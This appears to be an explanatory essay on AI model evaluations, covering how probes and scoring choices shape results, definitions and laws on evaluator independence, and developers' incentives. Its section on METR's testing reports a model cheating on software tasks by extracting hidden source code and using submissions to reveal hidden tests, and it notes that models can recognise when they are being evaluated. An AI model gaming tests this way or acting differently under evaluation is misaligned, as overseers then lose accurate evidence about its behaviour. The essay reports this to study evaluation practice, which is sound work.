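# Independent evaluation and cross-context probing of AI models: what each adds, and when evaluators are not independent

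## What an evaluation of an AI model claims, and two ways it can mislead

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a structured test and the claim someone draws from it. Developers, the companies that train the models, run evaluations before a release and use the results to decide whether to release the model, repair it first or block some of its uses. Governments and business customers rely on the same results, largely because nothing better is available. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its systems, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But the methods are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations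 as only beginning to emerge.

Evaluations can mislead for many reasons, including two that are largely unrelated. The evaluator may gain or lose by the result, as a developer does when it tests a model it is about to sell. Or the evaluator may have tested the model in one kind of situation while customers will use it in others. Independent evaluation, in which people free of the developer's undue influence test the model and publish what they find, addresses only the first problem. Cross-context probing, which means testing for the same behaviour in several deliberately different situations and comparing the results, addresses only the second.

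### From a worry to a published number

Suppose a furniture shop sets up a chatbot to answer customers on its website, by buying access to a developer's language model and writing instructions for it. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. The owner worries that the chatbot will promise a refund to someone who asks on day 45, and that she will then have to pay it or argue with the customer. She wants to know how often the model makes false promises.

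An evaluator who wants to tell her must first decide what counts as a false promise. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises defining what is being measured precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what anyone can later claim. (NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the European Union.) For example, an evaluator could defend either answer on whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" is a promise, and on whether it is a false one if a manager might have agreed, but the count will depend on the answers chosen.

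She also has to know whether she is measuring a capability or a propensity. A capability is what a model can do and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), how competently it does it under specific conditions. A propensity is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. The chatbot might promise the refund because it miscounts the days, which is a failure of capability, or it might count correctly and promise anyway because the customer is upset, which is a propensity. The customer sees the same words either way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists confusing the two among the common faults of propensity tests. It also models a propensity as something that can be too weak for a task as well as too strong. For example, a chatbot that refused every refund would score perfectly on a test for false promises, but it would also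 turn away customers on day 12 who are owed money, so a sensible evaluator tests those cases too.

A probe is a scenario given to the model, paired with a criterion for judging the response. For example, a customer might write that a sofa arrived 45 days ago and no longer suits the room, and ask for a refund. The criterion might be that a reply counts as a false promise if it would lead an ordinary customer to expect a refund. AI researchers also use the word for activation probes, which are simple classifiers they train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They use activation probes to read the model's internal state, and probes in the first sense to prompt behaviour and judge it.

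Every probe reaches the model inside a context, meaning everything around the tested request that can change the model's behaviour. The context includes the shop's system prompt (standing instructions that the customer never sees), the earlier turns of the conversation, the role the model has to play, the language, and any tools the model can use, such as a button that issues refunds. It also includes signs of being tested. An order numbered 12345 from a customer called Test User is a fairly obvious one, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most advanced models can often recognise an evaluation, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. A single-context test varies the questions and holds the context fixed. For example, it might send requests from a hundred different customers, but always in English, as the first message, and under the same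 short system prompt.

When the evaluator runs the probes, she has to decide how hard to try to bring out a behaviour or ability that the model may have. This effort is called elicitation. For a capability, it means better prompts, more computing time, useful tools, and perhaps switching off the safeguards that make a model refuse. For false promises, it is mostly a matter of how far the simulated customer pushes. Stopping after one polite question shows only how the chatbot responds to that question, while pushing until it gives way shows that it can, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Elicitation can also distort a result. An evaluator who refines her prompts on the same items that she later reports will get a flattering or alarming number that doesn't hold for fresh items, and NAAIMES ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes. The remedy is to tune on one set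 of items and report on another that nobody has looked at. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, she should also run each probe several times.

A person, a fixed rule, or a judge (a second language model working from written instructions) must score the replies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has automated the whole sequence in an open tool named Bloom. A researcher describes one behaviour. Bloom's models write scenarios for it, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt and an environment, then run the conversations with the model under test. A judge scores each transcript for how strongly the behaviour is present. Anthropic's technical report on Bloom defines its main measure, the elicitation rate, as the proportion of conversations whose score passes a threshold. The test suites that Anthropic published with the tool had 100 conversations each and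 used a threshold of 7 out of 10. A threshold of 5 could have produced higher rates from the same transcripts.

If the evaluator of the shop's chatbot runs 100 conversations with day-45 customers and the judge finds two false promises, she could make different claims from that result. She might write "in 2 of 100 short English conversations under this system prompt, the model promised a refund that the policy forbids", or she might write "the model rarely makes false promises". Of the two, people will repeat the second. If she works for the developer, it will probably appear in the model's system card, the document that a developer issues with a new model. Bengio and colleagues describe publishing pre-release test results in system cards as common practice. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) observes that system cards report observed behaviour alongside safety conclusions, and a hurried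 reader can easily mistake a conclusion for an observation. NPR found that developers sometimes give few details of how they reached their results.

### From the report to the test, and from the test to the shop

The shop owner saw none of those 100 conversations. She has a sentence in a system card, and to act on it she must infer both that the test showed what the sentence claims and that the chatbot will behave on her website as it did in the test.

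The first inference can go wrong in many ways without anybody lying. The developer may have run three versions of the test and reported the gentlest, decided that "I'm sure we can sort something out" was not a promise, or dropped a batch of Spanish conversations because the judge seemed unreliable in Spanish. An honest person could defend each of these choices, but a person who hopes for a low number will tend to find the favourable ones more defensible. The owner can't tell from outside whether this happened, because the sentence in the system card would probably read the same either way. A stake in the result therefore weakens the inference even when the evaluator has been scrupulous.

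Some partial fixes don't depend on who the evaluator is. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute describes writing down its methods, its scoring rules and the kinds of headline statement it expects before it starts work on a model, which leaves less room for convenient choices afterwards. Publishing the transcripts would also help. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of researchers' advice about evaluations, found that the advice covers reporting far more than how to run the tests. So the field seems to regard the first inference as the weaker one, or at least the one it knows how to fix.

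The second inference can fail even when the report is accurate. The owner's customers write at midnight, in two languages, after twenty messages, and some of them insist that a member of staff has already agreed to the refund. Her system prompt tells the chatbot to keep people happy. If the developer tested none of this, the 2% is a correct rate for different conditions. Adding probes of the same kind would not help much. Ten thousand polite first messages would give a very precise rate for polite first messages, but little information about how the chatbot handles her customers. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

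A shared word often hides the gap between what the developer tested and what the shop uses. Both may say "the model" and "customer service" but mean different things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this the easiest way to conceal a missing step. A less obvious problem is that two sound findings may not combine, because the first does not lead to the situation the second covers. Suppose the owner's records show that her staff catch nearly every improper refund offer in outgoing emails. She can't combine this with the developer's 2% to predict almost no trouble from the chat, because no staff member reads the chat before the customer does. Reynolds adds that no single party sees the whole chain. Here, the developer has never read the shop's system prompt, and the shop has never read the developer's transcripts.

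The older terms "internal validity" and "external validity" cover some of this. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports an interpretation within the setting studied, and external validity concerns whether that support extends to the people, circumstances and times in which the system will be used. The second inference is close to external validity. The first is broader than internal validity because it also covers whether the report is complete and candid. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test itself, a view that suits both inferences. For example, the same 100 conversations can support the narrow claim about short English exchanges very well but hardly support the broad claim about false promises.

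### Who tests, and in how many contexts

"Cross-context probing" is a descriptive phrase rather than the established name of one method. Researchers also write about multi-prompt evaluation, framing effects, deployment-context evaluation or conditional behaviour, and a literature search needs all of those terms. Automated tools can do this kind of probing. Petri, another open tool from Anthropic, uses an automated agent to hold varied conversations with a model, with simulated users and tools. But if an evaluator tests forty situations and publishes only one average, that average depends on the mix of situations, a weakness that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* finds in many propensity tests. The owner needs separate rates for angry and polite customers.

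Crossing the number of contexts with the identity of the tester gives four cases.

| Who tests | Contexts | What the shop owner still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | One | Whether 2% is a fair account of the test, and whether it holds for any other prompt, language or customer |
| Developer | Several | Whether the developer published every context it tried, and scored all of them by the same rule |
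| Independent evaluator | One | Whether the rate holds anywhere outside that context |
| Independent evaluator | Several | How the model behaves in contexts that nobody tried, and whether it recognised the tests as tests |

People most often misjudge the two middle rows. If an outside evaluator reruns the developer's 100 conversations and again finds two false promises, the owner can now believe the sentence in the system card, but she learns nothing new about her midnight customers. She learns a great deal about them if the developer publishes separate rates for forty contexts, from 0% with polite customers to 30% with angry ones, and she trusts the figures. She has some reason to trust the 30%, because the developer had no interest in inventing it. I would not rank one of these evaluations above the other in general, because their value depends on which inference the owner has more reason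 to doubt.

The table's rows also overlap more than they appear to. A developer with a stake in the result may choose easy contexts, so the stake can weaken the second inference as well as the first. Outside evaluators vary in how independent they are, and using one solves this problem only if they choose different contexts. An evaluator who is short of time may well reuse the developer's.

Even the last row leaves much uncertain. The forty contexts may all look like tests, unlike the shop's website. NAAIMES warns that a model which never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test, and that measuring such unspoken awareness is an open research problem. The AI Security Institute thought the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. The AI companies and outside evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 also thought the science was still far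 from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

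## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator from outside the developer may still depend on the developer for money, access to the model or permission to publish. "Third party" means only that the evaluator works for someone else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates confirmation from independence in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It writes that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, and that in appropriate contexts they may also "add robust methodological independence". An outsider who reproduces the developer's 2% figure under the developer's scoring rules has confirmed a claim, but she may not have been free to choose harder conversations or to publish a worse figure.

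Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, four groups of researchers described what else evaluators need. They broadly agree that evaluators must control their own methods, but disagree about money, who should check on evaluators, and whether one well-run test is enough.

### Four definitions

The narrowest comes from AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, Stosz's group, issued in 2025. It lists minimum operating conditions for a single evaluation, most of which are summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026). The evaluator must be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally to inspect its internals. She needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. She must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results, which the standard calls analytic autonomy, and be open about her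 methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that under the standard, payment may not depend on the results, and the evaluator has to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure doesn't remove the dependence, but it lets readers discount the result if they can judge by how much.

Brundage and colleagues set stricter conditions for audits, in which outsiders with access to confidential material check a developer's safety claims and practices as well as its models. They say an audit firm should avoid earning a material share of its revenue from any one client and should keep its audits separate from its consulting. People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should sit out a cooling-off period. In the main text, they say individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they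 assess, but a footnote limits the ban on direct equity to lead auditors. Lead auditors must also disclose indirect conflicts, such as owning a stock-market fund that holds some of the company's shares. Everyone else on the audit must disclose any equity but may keep it.

Adan and colleagues studied evaluators in Africa, many of whom ran their tests on borrowed computing power. They define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They add that evaluators need the operational capability to run and repeat the tests, and the institutional continuity to keep assessing over time. They treat all of these conditions as necessary and none as a substitute for another, since an evaluator who is free to publish can still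 lose access to the computing power she needs for testing.

Several American states have begun to write independent verification organisations into law. Proponents envisage these as licensed, expert-led bodies that impartially assess whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) require that neither the organisation nor its staff begin with a preferred finding or an interest in a particular outcome. Both may hold views about AI, provided those views don't decide the findings in advance. A separate oversight body would decide who qualifies, because such an organisation can't credibly vouch for its own staff and methods.

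These definitions conflict less than they appear to over who may tell evaluators what to do. Adan and colleagues want evaluators to choose what they test without needing permission from the firms that build the models or supply the computers. Kalkar and colleagues don't give those firms the final decision either. They would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need an independent evaluation, and let the oversight body judge whether evaluators' requests for information are proportionate. Evaluators would still depend on lawmakers and the oversight body, however. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors free from political as well as commercial influence, would presumably ask who appoints the overseers.

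AEF-1 and Adan and colleagues differ more deeply on how long an evaluator's access should last. An evaluator can meet every AEF-1 condition in spring with access that expires in June. That may be enough to support a claim about one version of a model, but it is of little use to a customer whose supplier updates the model in July.

### Who designs the test, and who controls what it runs on

Adan and colleagues build their definition into a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluator tests and how she tests and scores it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing resources, data, money and model access the evaluation runs on, and over the terms on which others may use them.

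Design authority has two levels. If a developer added 200 complaints from the furniture shop's customers to its test, the shop owner would have contributed content, but the developer would still decide what counted as a false promise and who scored the replies. Adan and colleagues call this second level framework authority. For infrastructure, they ask whether the evaluator controls the resources for the funded period and whether a provider could withdraw them at will. So they count a grant from a charitable foundation as the evaluator's own, but free computing credits from a technology company as only partly hers.

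Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who holds design authority | Who holds infrastructure authority | An example, with its rating for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or the evaluator in part | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten fraud and phishing tasks for a joint test that Singapore's institute ran on its own platform (minimal) |
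| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | An African research community built Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, and ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with free credits from OpenAI (partial) |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition on processors that a foundation grant paid for (high) |
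| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that other institutes had designed (no rating) |

The ratings have four levels of independence, which are none, minimal, partial and high. An evaluator with no independence has no documented control over targets, execution or publication. One with minimal independence contributes content but cannot run or continue the evaluation. One with partial independence controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. One with high independence is limited only by a shortage of resources. Three researchers used public documents to rate twelve African projects, each coding every project separately before they settled their disagreements. No project with design authority alone was rated above partial. Sunbird and SAfriSenti (a South African study of sentiment in tweets)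 were the only projects with both kinds of authority and the only ones rated high.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so evaluators who control their infrastructure were bound to score better. With twelve cases, they claim to have documented a pattern but not to have established it statistically. The scheme is more useful for working out what a given evaluator lacks. In a study of fetal ultrasound led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The hospitals were kept out by a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, which donated processors would not have fixed. The Uhura team, by contrast, already had its own design and needed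 secure access.

The ratings also don't measure whether an evaluator has a stake in the result, which matters to the shop owner. Sunbird trained the speech models it evaluated, and Lelapa AI, a South African company rated as having constrained independence, also tested a language model of its own. Adan and colleagues explain that the framework applies whether evaluators assess their own models or other people's, and that independence from the developer is an additional matter when the evaluator and developer are different. A large developer with its own data centres could therefore rate well on infrastructure while testing a product it was about to sell. Anyone worried about that stake also needs rules like those of Brundage and colleagues.

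### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the United States have begun to require independence, although there is no agreed definition of it. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the strictest state law in Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of statutes and bills, because developers can't opt out. From 2028, large frontier developers, the companies behind the most capable models, must undergo an annual independent third-party audit of catastrophic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies, and the law names no authority to designate them.

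"Financial independence" can be read narrowly or broadly. If it rules out only shares and loans, an ordinary audit firm could comply by checking its staff's investments. If it also rules out fees from the developer, someone else must pay, perhaps through a fund of the kind Kalkar and colleagues discuss. Their summary also refers to frontier companies in the plural, whereas Brundage and colleagues' rule on equity covers only the company under audit. This difference matters if an auditor owns shares in a rival, because the auditor might then profit from a damaging report.

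California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations. Applicants must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry and requires AI auditors to register by 2029. The registry identifies who works as an auditor, but whether an auditor is independent of a particular client depends on the terms of each engagement.

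A bill in Ohio, HB 628, would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that show independence from the AI industry. Under a strict reading, that requirement could exclude someone whom Illinois would accept, such as a consultant who earns her living from smaller AI firms. Unusually, the bill would also let the state revoke the licence if an organisation stopped being independent.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets an expectation that third-party evaluators receive "appropriate" access to a model, but does not define what that means in practice. An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer could still receive too little access to reach her own conclusions. Financial independence and adequate access are separate requirements, and a law can secure one without the other.

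### Four hard cases

Suppose a member of another department reviews a colleague's evaluation report before the developer publishes it. She may catch a miscounted batch or an overgenerous scoring rule, and she may answer to a different manager. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal audit teams have some operational independence from product teams, but think this isn't enough on its own to give credible assurance. The developer pays her, controls the computers and decides what to publish, so she would also fall well short of Adan and colleagues' definition. Kalkar and colleagues think internal testing can sometimes be enough, but she isn't an independent evaluator even when a particular use doesn't require one.

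A university researcher tests a developer's model with free credits from that developer. She chooses the questions, scores the answers and writes the paper, but Adan and colleagues would normally call her partially independent because the developer can end her access. They checked the published terms of the access programmes that the African projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. They also cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, even if nobody asks them to.

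If an evaluator paid for her own credits, they would no longer be a gift, but the developer would still control her account. A grant that pays for computers would help if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, because she could then run the model herself. For a closed model, she would still need the developer's service. Two projects also received the same "partial" rating despite having very different conflicts of interest. Uhura's team used OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. Lelapa used Microsoft's credits to test its own model.

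A government institute with a public budget, permanent staff and no shares in any developer meets the financial rules for independence better than almost any private auditor. But if it can examine an unreleased model only when the developer agrees, it can't freely choose which models to test or be sure of testing the next release, and it might hesitate to publish a harsh finding. It then depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies, as Kalkar and colleagues say the whole practice of independent evaluation does.

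The same institute may be much more independent once the model is on sale, because it can then buy access like any customer. For tests that need only the model's replies, it may come close to high independence. So whether it is independent depends partly on which claim it wants to make. Kalkar and colleagues would strengthen its position before release by letting an arbitration authority settle disputes over access. Brundage and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is that the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

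Suppose an engineer leaves a developer, joins an evaluation firm and keeps her shares. The definitions differ on whether she is independent of her old employer. Under the footnote in *Frontier AI Auditing*, she can't lead an audit of the company, but she could work on one if she disclosed the shares. Kalkar and colleagues' standard seems stricter, because the shares give her an interest in a favourable finding whatever her job title. Adan and colleagues' definition fits her case awkwardly because it deals with influence from developers and suppliers, while her motive comes from her own shares and nobody is pressuring her.

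Telling an evaluator who used to work for a developer to sell her shares in it may not work. Many developers are private companies, and Brundage and colleagues note that former employees may find it difficult to sell their shares at short notice. Selling would also leave other ties in place. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator who learned what to worry about at the company may overlook the same things the company overlooked, and a register of shareholdings would not reveal this.

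### Whether independence is a matter of degree

Adan and colleagues treat judgement, capability and continuity as necessary conditions for independence, which suggests that an evaluator either is independent or isn't. But they also rate independence on four levels, which is difficult to reconcile with that definition. All twelve African projects ran on time-limited resources, and none documented the combination of dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate that standing evaluation would need. On a strict reading, even Sunbird and SAfriSenti, which were rated highly, don't meet the continuity condition. The definition makes more sense as a description of full independence, and the levels as a measure of how close a project comes to it.

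Some elements of independence vary by degree. A firm can earn 2% of its fees from one developer, or 60%. According to Brundage and colleagues, other professions have commonly set the threshold for material dependence at 10% or 15% of annual fees. They suspect that AI auditing may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers to have as clients. Any such threshold is a convention, but regulators need one to decide whether an audit satisfies the law.

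An evaluator's strengths can't make up for some faults. If her fee depends on a favourable result, a longer testing period does not repair the evaluation. If the developer can suppress any finding it dislikes, it doesn't help the public that she has her own data centre, because they will see only the findings the developer tolerates. But she can deal honestly with a shortage of time or computing power by making a smaller claim. "We tested only short English conversations, for three days" may be a sound statement if she is independent. A statement that the developer could have blocked is harder to interpret, even if the developer never used that power.

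A buyer such as the shop owner therefore learns little from the word "independent" alone in a system card. She would learn more from a few lines about who paid for the evaluation, who chose the tests, who could have stopped publication and whether the evaluator can test the next version. Adan and colleagues declined to turn their ratings into numbers because they thought numbers would imply more precision than their evidence could support. A single score would also hide which of the owner's questions had a bad answer.

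### Whether strict rules leave too few evaluators

A practical objection to strict independence rules is that most of the people who best understand these models have worked for the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues report that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier companies, and that excluding them all could leave the pool of qualified auditors too small. Kalkar and colleagues likewise describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. The objection is serious because an independent evaluator without enough expertise may not be able to tell a broken test from a safe model.

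The scarcity of evaluators is an argument against only some of the independence rules. Long cooling-off periods and bans on shareholding shrink the pool of evaluators. Nobody is excluded by rules that fees may not depend on results, that evaluators choose their own metrics, or that they disclose their investments. Most of AEF-1's conditions, as described by Adan et al. and Brundage et al., also exclude nobody, so scarcity doesn't justify omitting them.

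Where conflict rules do exclude experts, Brundage and colleagues propose varying the restriction by role. If a long cooling-off period would be prohibitive, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, while someone without those ties leads the audit and answers for its conclusions. The auditors should justify and prominently disclose any such departure from normal practice. They could cheat by appointing a respectable figurehead and letting the subcontractor run the audit. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict rules, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. But a signature would not give a weak lead the knowledge to challenge the subcontractor, so the compromise works only if the lead is also competent.

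*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of evaluators who work inside developers, recommends cooling-off periods for these evaluators, mainly to stop them from carrying a developer's secrets to its competitors. Developers therefore have their own reason to accept such periods. As a precedent, the study cites a US law that makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A year's wait would probably be a greater burden for an AI specialist than for a bank examiner, because knowledge of current AI systems goes out of date faster.

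The size of the pool also depends on what counts as competence. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the setting in which a system will operate, as well as specialists in interviewing, risk analysis and adversarial testing. An evaluation of a shop's chatbot could use someone who has handled refund complaints for ten years, and she is unlikely to own shares in an AI developer. Outsiders who are given access to a company can also acquire at least some inside knowledge without having been employees. During a pilot in which its evaluators worked inside Anthropic, the nonprofit evaluator METR found a flaw in the company's internal monitoring that was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

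Strict terms may still reduce the number of evaluations in another way. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can refuse her or choose someone more accommodating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that voluntary scrutiny can expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks that those who take no part avoid. If too few developers are willing to be audited, relaxing the rules on evaluators' shareholdings would do little to help. A legal duty such as the one in Illinois at least removes the option of having no audit.

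## Why a developer's own evaluation may not count as independent

A developer's test of its own model isn't independent under any of the definitions above. But the shop owner could fairly ask why that should make her trust the developer's 2% any less if its testers are honest and good at their jobs.

The case for trusting it less has four premises:

1. The developer gains if the result is favourable.
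2. An evaluation leaves many choices open, such as how hard to push the model, how to score its replies, where to set the threshold for a worrying score, when to stop testing and what to publish.
3. A stake in the result can sway those choices even when everyone involved is honest.
4. People outside the developer usually can't see the choices, so they can't correct for them.

If these premises hold, the owner should want someone without that stake to confirm the result before she relies on it heavily. The result could still be correct. Each premise also faces a serious objection, and some of the objections narrow the conclusion.

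### What a developer stands to gain and lose

A lot of money now depends on evaluation results. The best-known example is METR's 50% time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to achieve longer time horizons, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that time horizons will keep growing.

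A developer can also benefit from a low score. Under the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has to add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The same company could therefore prefer a high score in its launch announcement and a low one in its safety report. These two pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because the company can use different tests or scoring rules in the two documents.

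A developer also needs accurate results for its own purposes. Its engineers can't fix false promises that they haven't noticed, and a company that underestimated what its model can do might release something dangerous. This is a good reason to expect developers to take internal testing seriously, but not necessarily to publish what they find. Some errors also hurt the developer much less than its customers, such as the shop that has to pay when the chatbot promises a refund its policy forbids.

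A developer also has a reputational reason to report accurate results, because it could lose customers if anyone discovered that a figure was misleading. This incentive is strongest where outsiders can run the same test and weakest for unreleased models and internal data, where buyers and governments depend most on the developer's word.

Developers sometimes publish figures that could help their competitors, but even then outsiders may not be sure what the figures mean. In November 2026, OpenAI released its internal measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but argues that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighs this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the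 company but points out that scores vary with the dataset and with how a model splits up text, which makes developers hard to compare. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) saw how much a single scoring choice can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that METR would score it on. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other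 public model tested with the same agent software, and had to decide how to count those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discarded them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An honest evaluator could defend any of these rules. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the task as set, but if it could have solved the task honestly, this rule may understate what it can do. Counting cheating as success credits the model with reaching the goal, which may be what matters to someone who worries about how far an AI agent will go to reach one. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, even though this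 rule sounds neutral. The news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lower figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A press office could have used the higher figure, from the same runs, to write a very different headline.

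The confidence interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40, and both of the other estimates are higher than that. The interval covers the statistical uncertainty under one scoring rule, but not the uncertainty about which rule to use. Someone who read only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would probably think the range showed how uncertain the figure was.

METR is not part of OpenAI, so the episode is evidence that evaluators have a lot of discretion, not that developers abuse it. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. It instead used the long-term trend, along with other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An evaluator with a stake in the result could have published only one of the figures without saying anything false.

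The usual remedy is to fix the scoring rules in advance. METR already had a standard rule, which kept it from picking the number it liked best. But it still didn't trust the result, because so much depended on how it detected and treated the cheating. It adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators exercise some discretion before scoring begins. Rules written in advance help most with behaviour that evaluators have seen before, but new models often behave in ways they haven't seen.

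### When the developer's own model does the grading

A developer might hope to avoid wishful scoring by having a model do the scoring, but using its own model creates another difficulty. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

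TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July, researchers sampled 20% of the work each week, and an agent built on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

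Disclosing this was right, but readers still can't tell from it how far to adjust the 26%. Someone at Anthropic had to choose the rater and decide how to apply the scale, so human discretion moved from the rating to the setup. Another problem would remain even if the company had no stake in the result, because Claude did much of the work it rated. If it tends to overlook how much a person corrected, it may do so again when it rates the task, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. A rival's model might not make the same error. Having outsiders rate a few hundred of the tasks by hand would be a better check, since they could also question the instructions.

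It isn't clear which answer Anthropic would prefer. A figure of 26% might impress an investor and alarm a regulator, so a sceptical reader can't assume that the truth is worse, as she might with the shop chatbot's 2% rate of false promises.

The method still has practical advantages. Few outsiders could have seen 15,000 confidential tasks, and paying people to rate that many regularly would be expensive. A biased rater can also measure change fairly well if its bias stays constant. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for the rater's bias to explain, unless Anthropic changed the rater or its instructions during that time.

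People inside a company can also be poor judges of their own work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Its author's best guess, in which he has low confidence, is that AI speeds up their labour by a factor of about 1.55. He suspects that well-informed employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than 4. Access to confidential evidence doesn't necessarily settle such questions either, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports several plausible interpretations of much of that evidence.

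### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medical researchers have long measured how a stake in the outcome affects research. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and most trial reports declare who paid, so researchers can sort the trials by funding and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* notes that these researchers often treat industry funding like the treatment in a medical study.

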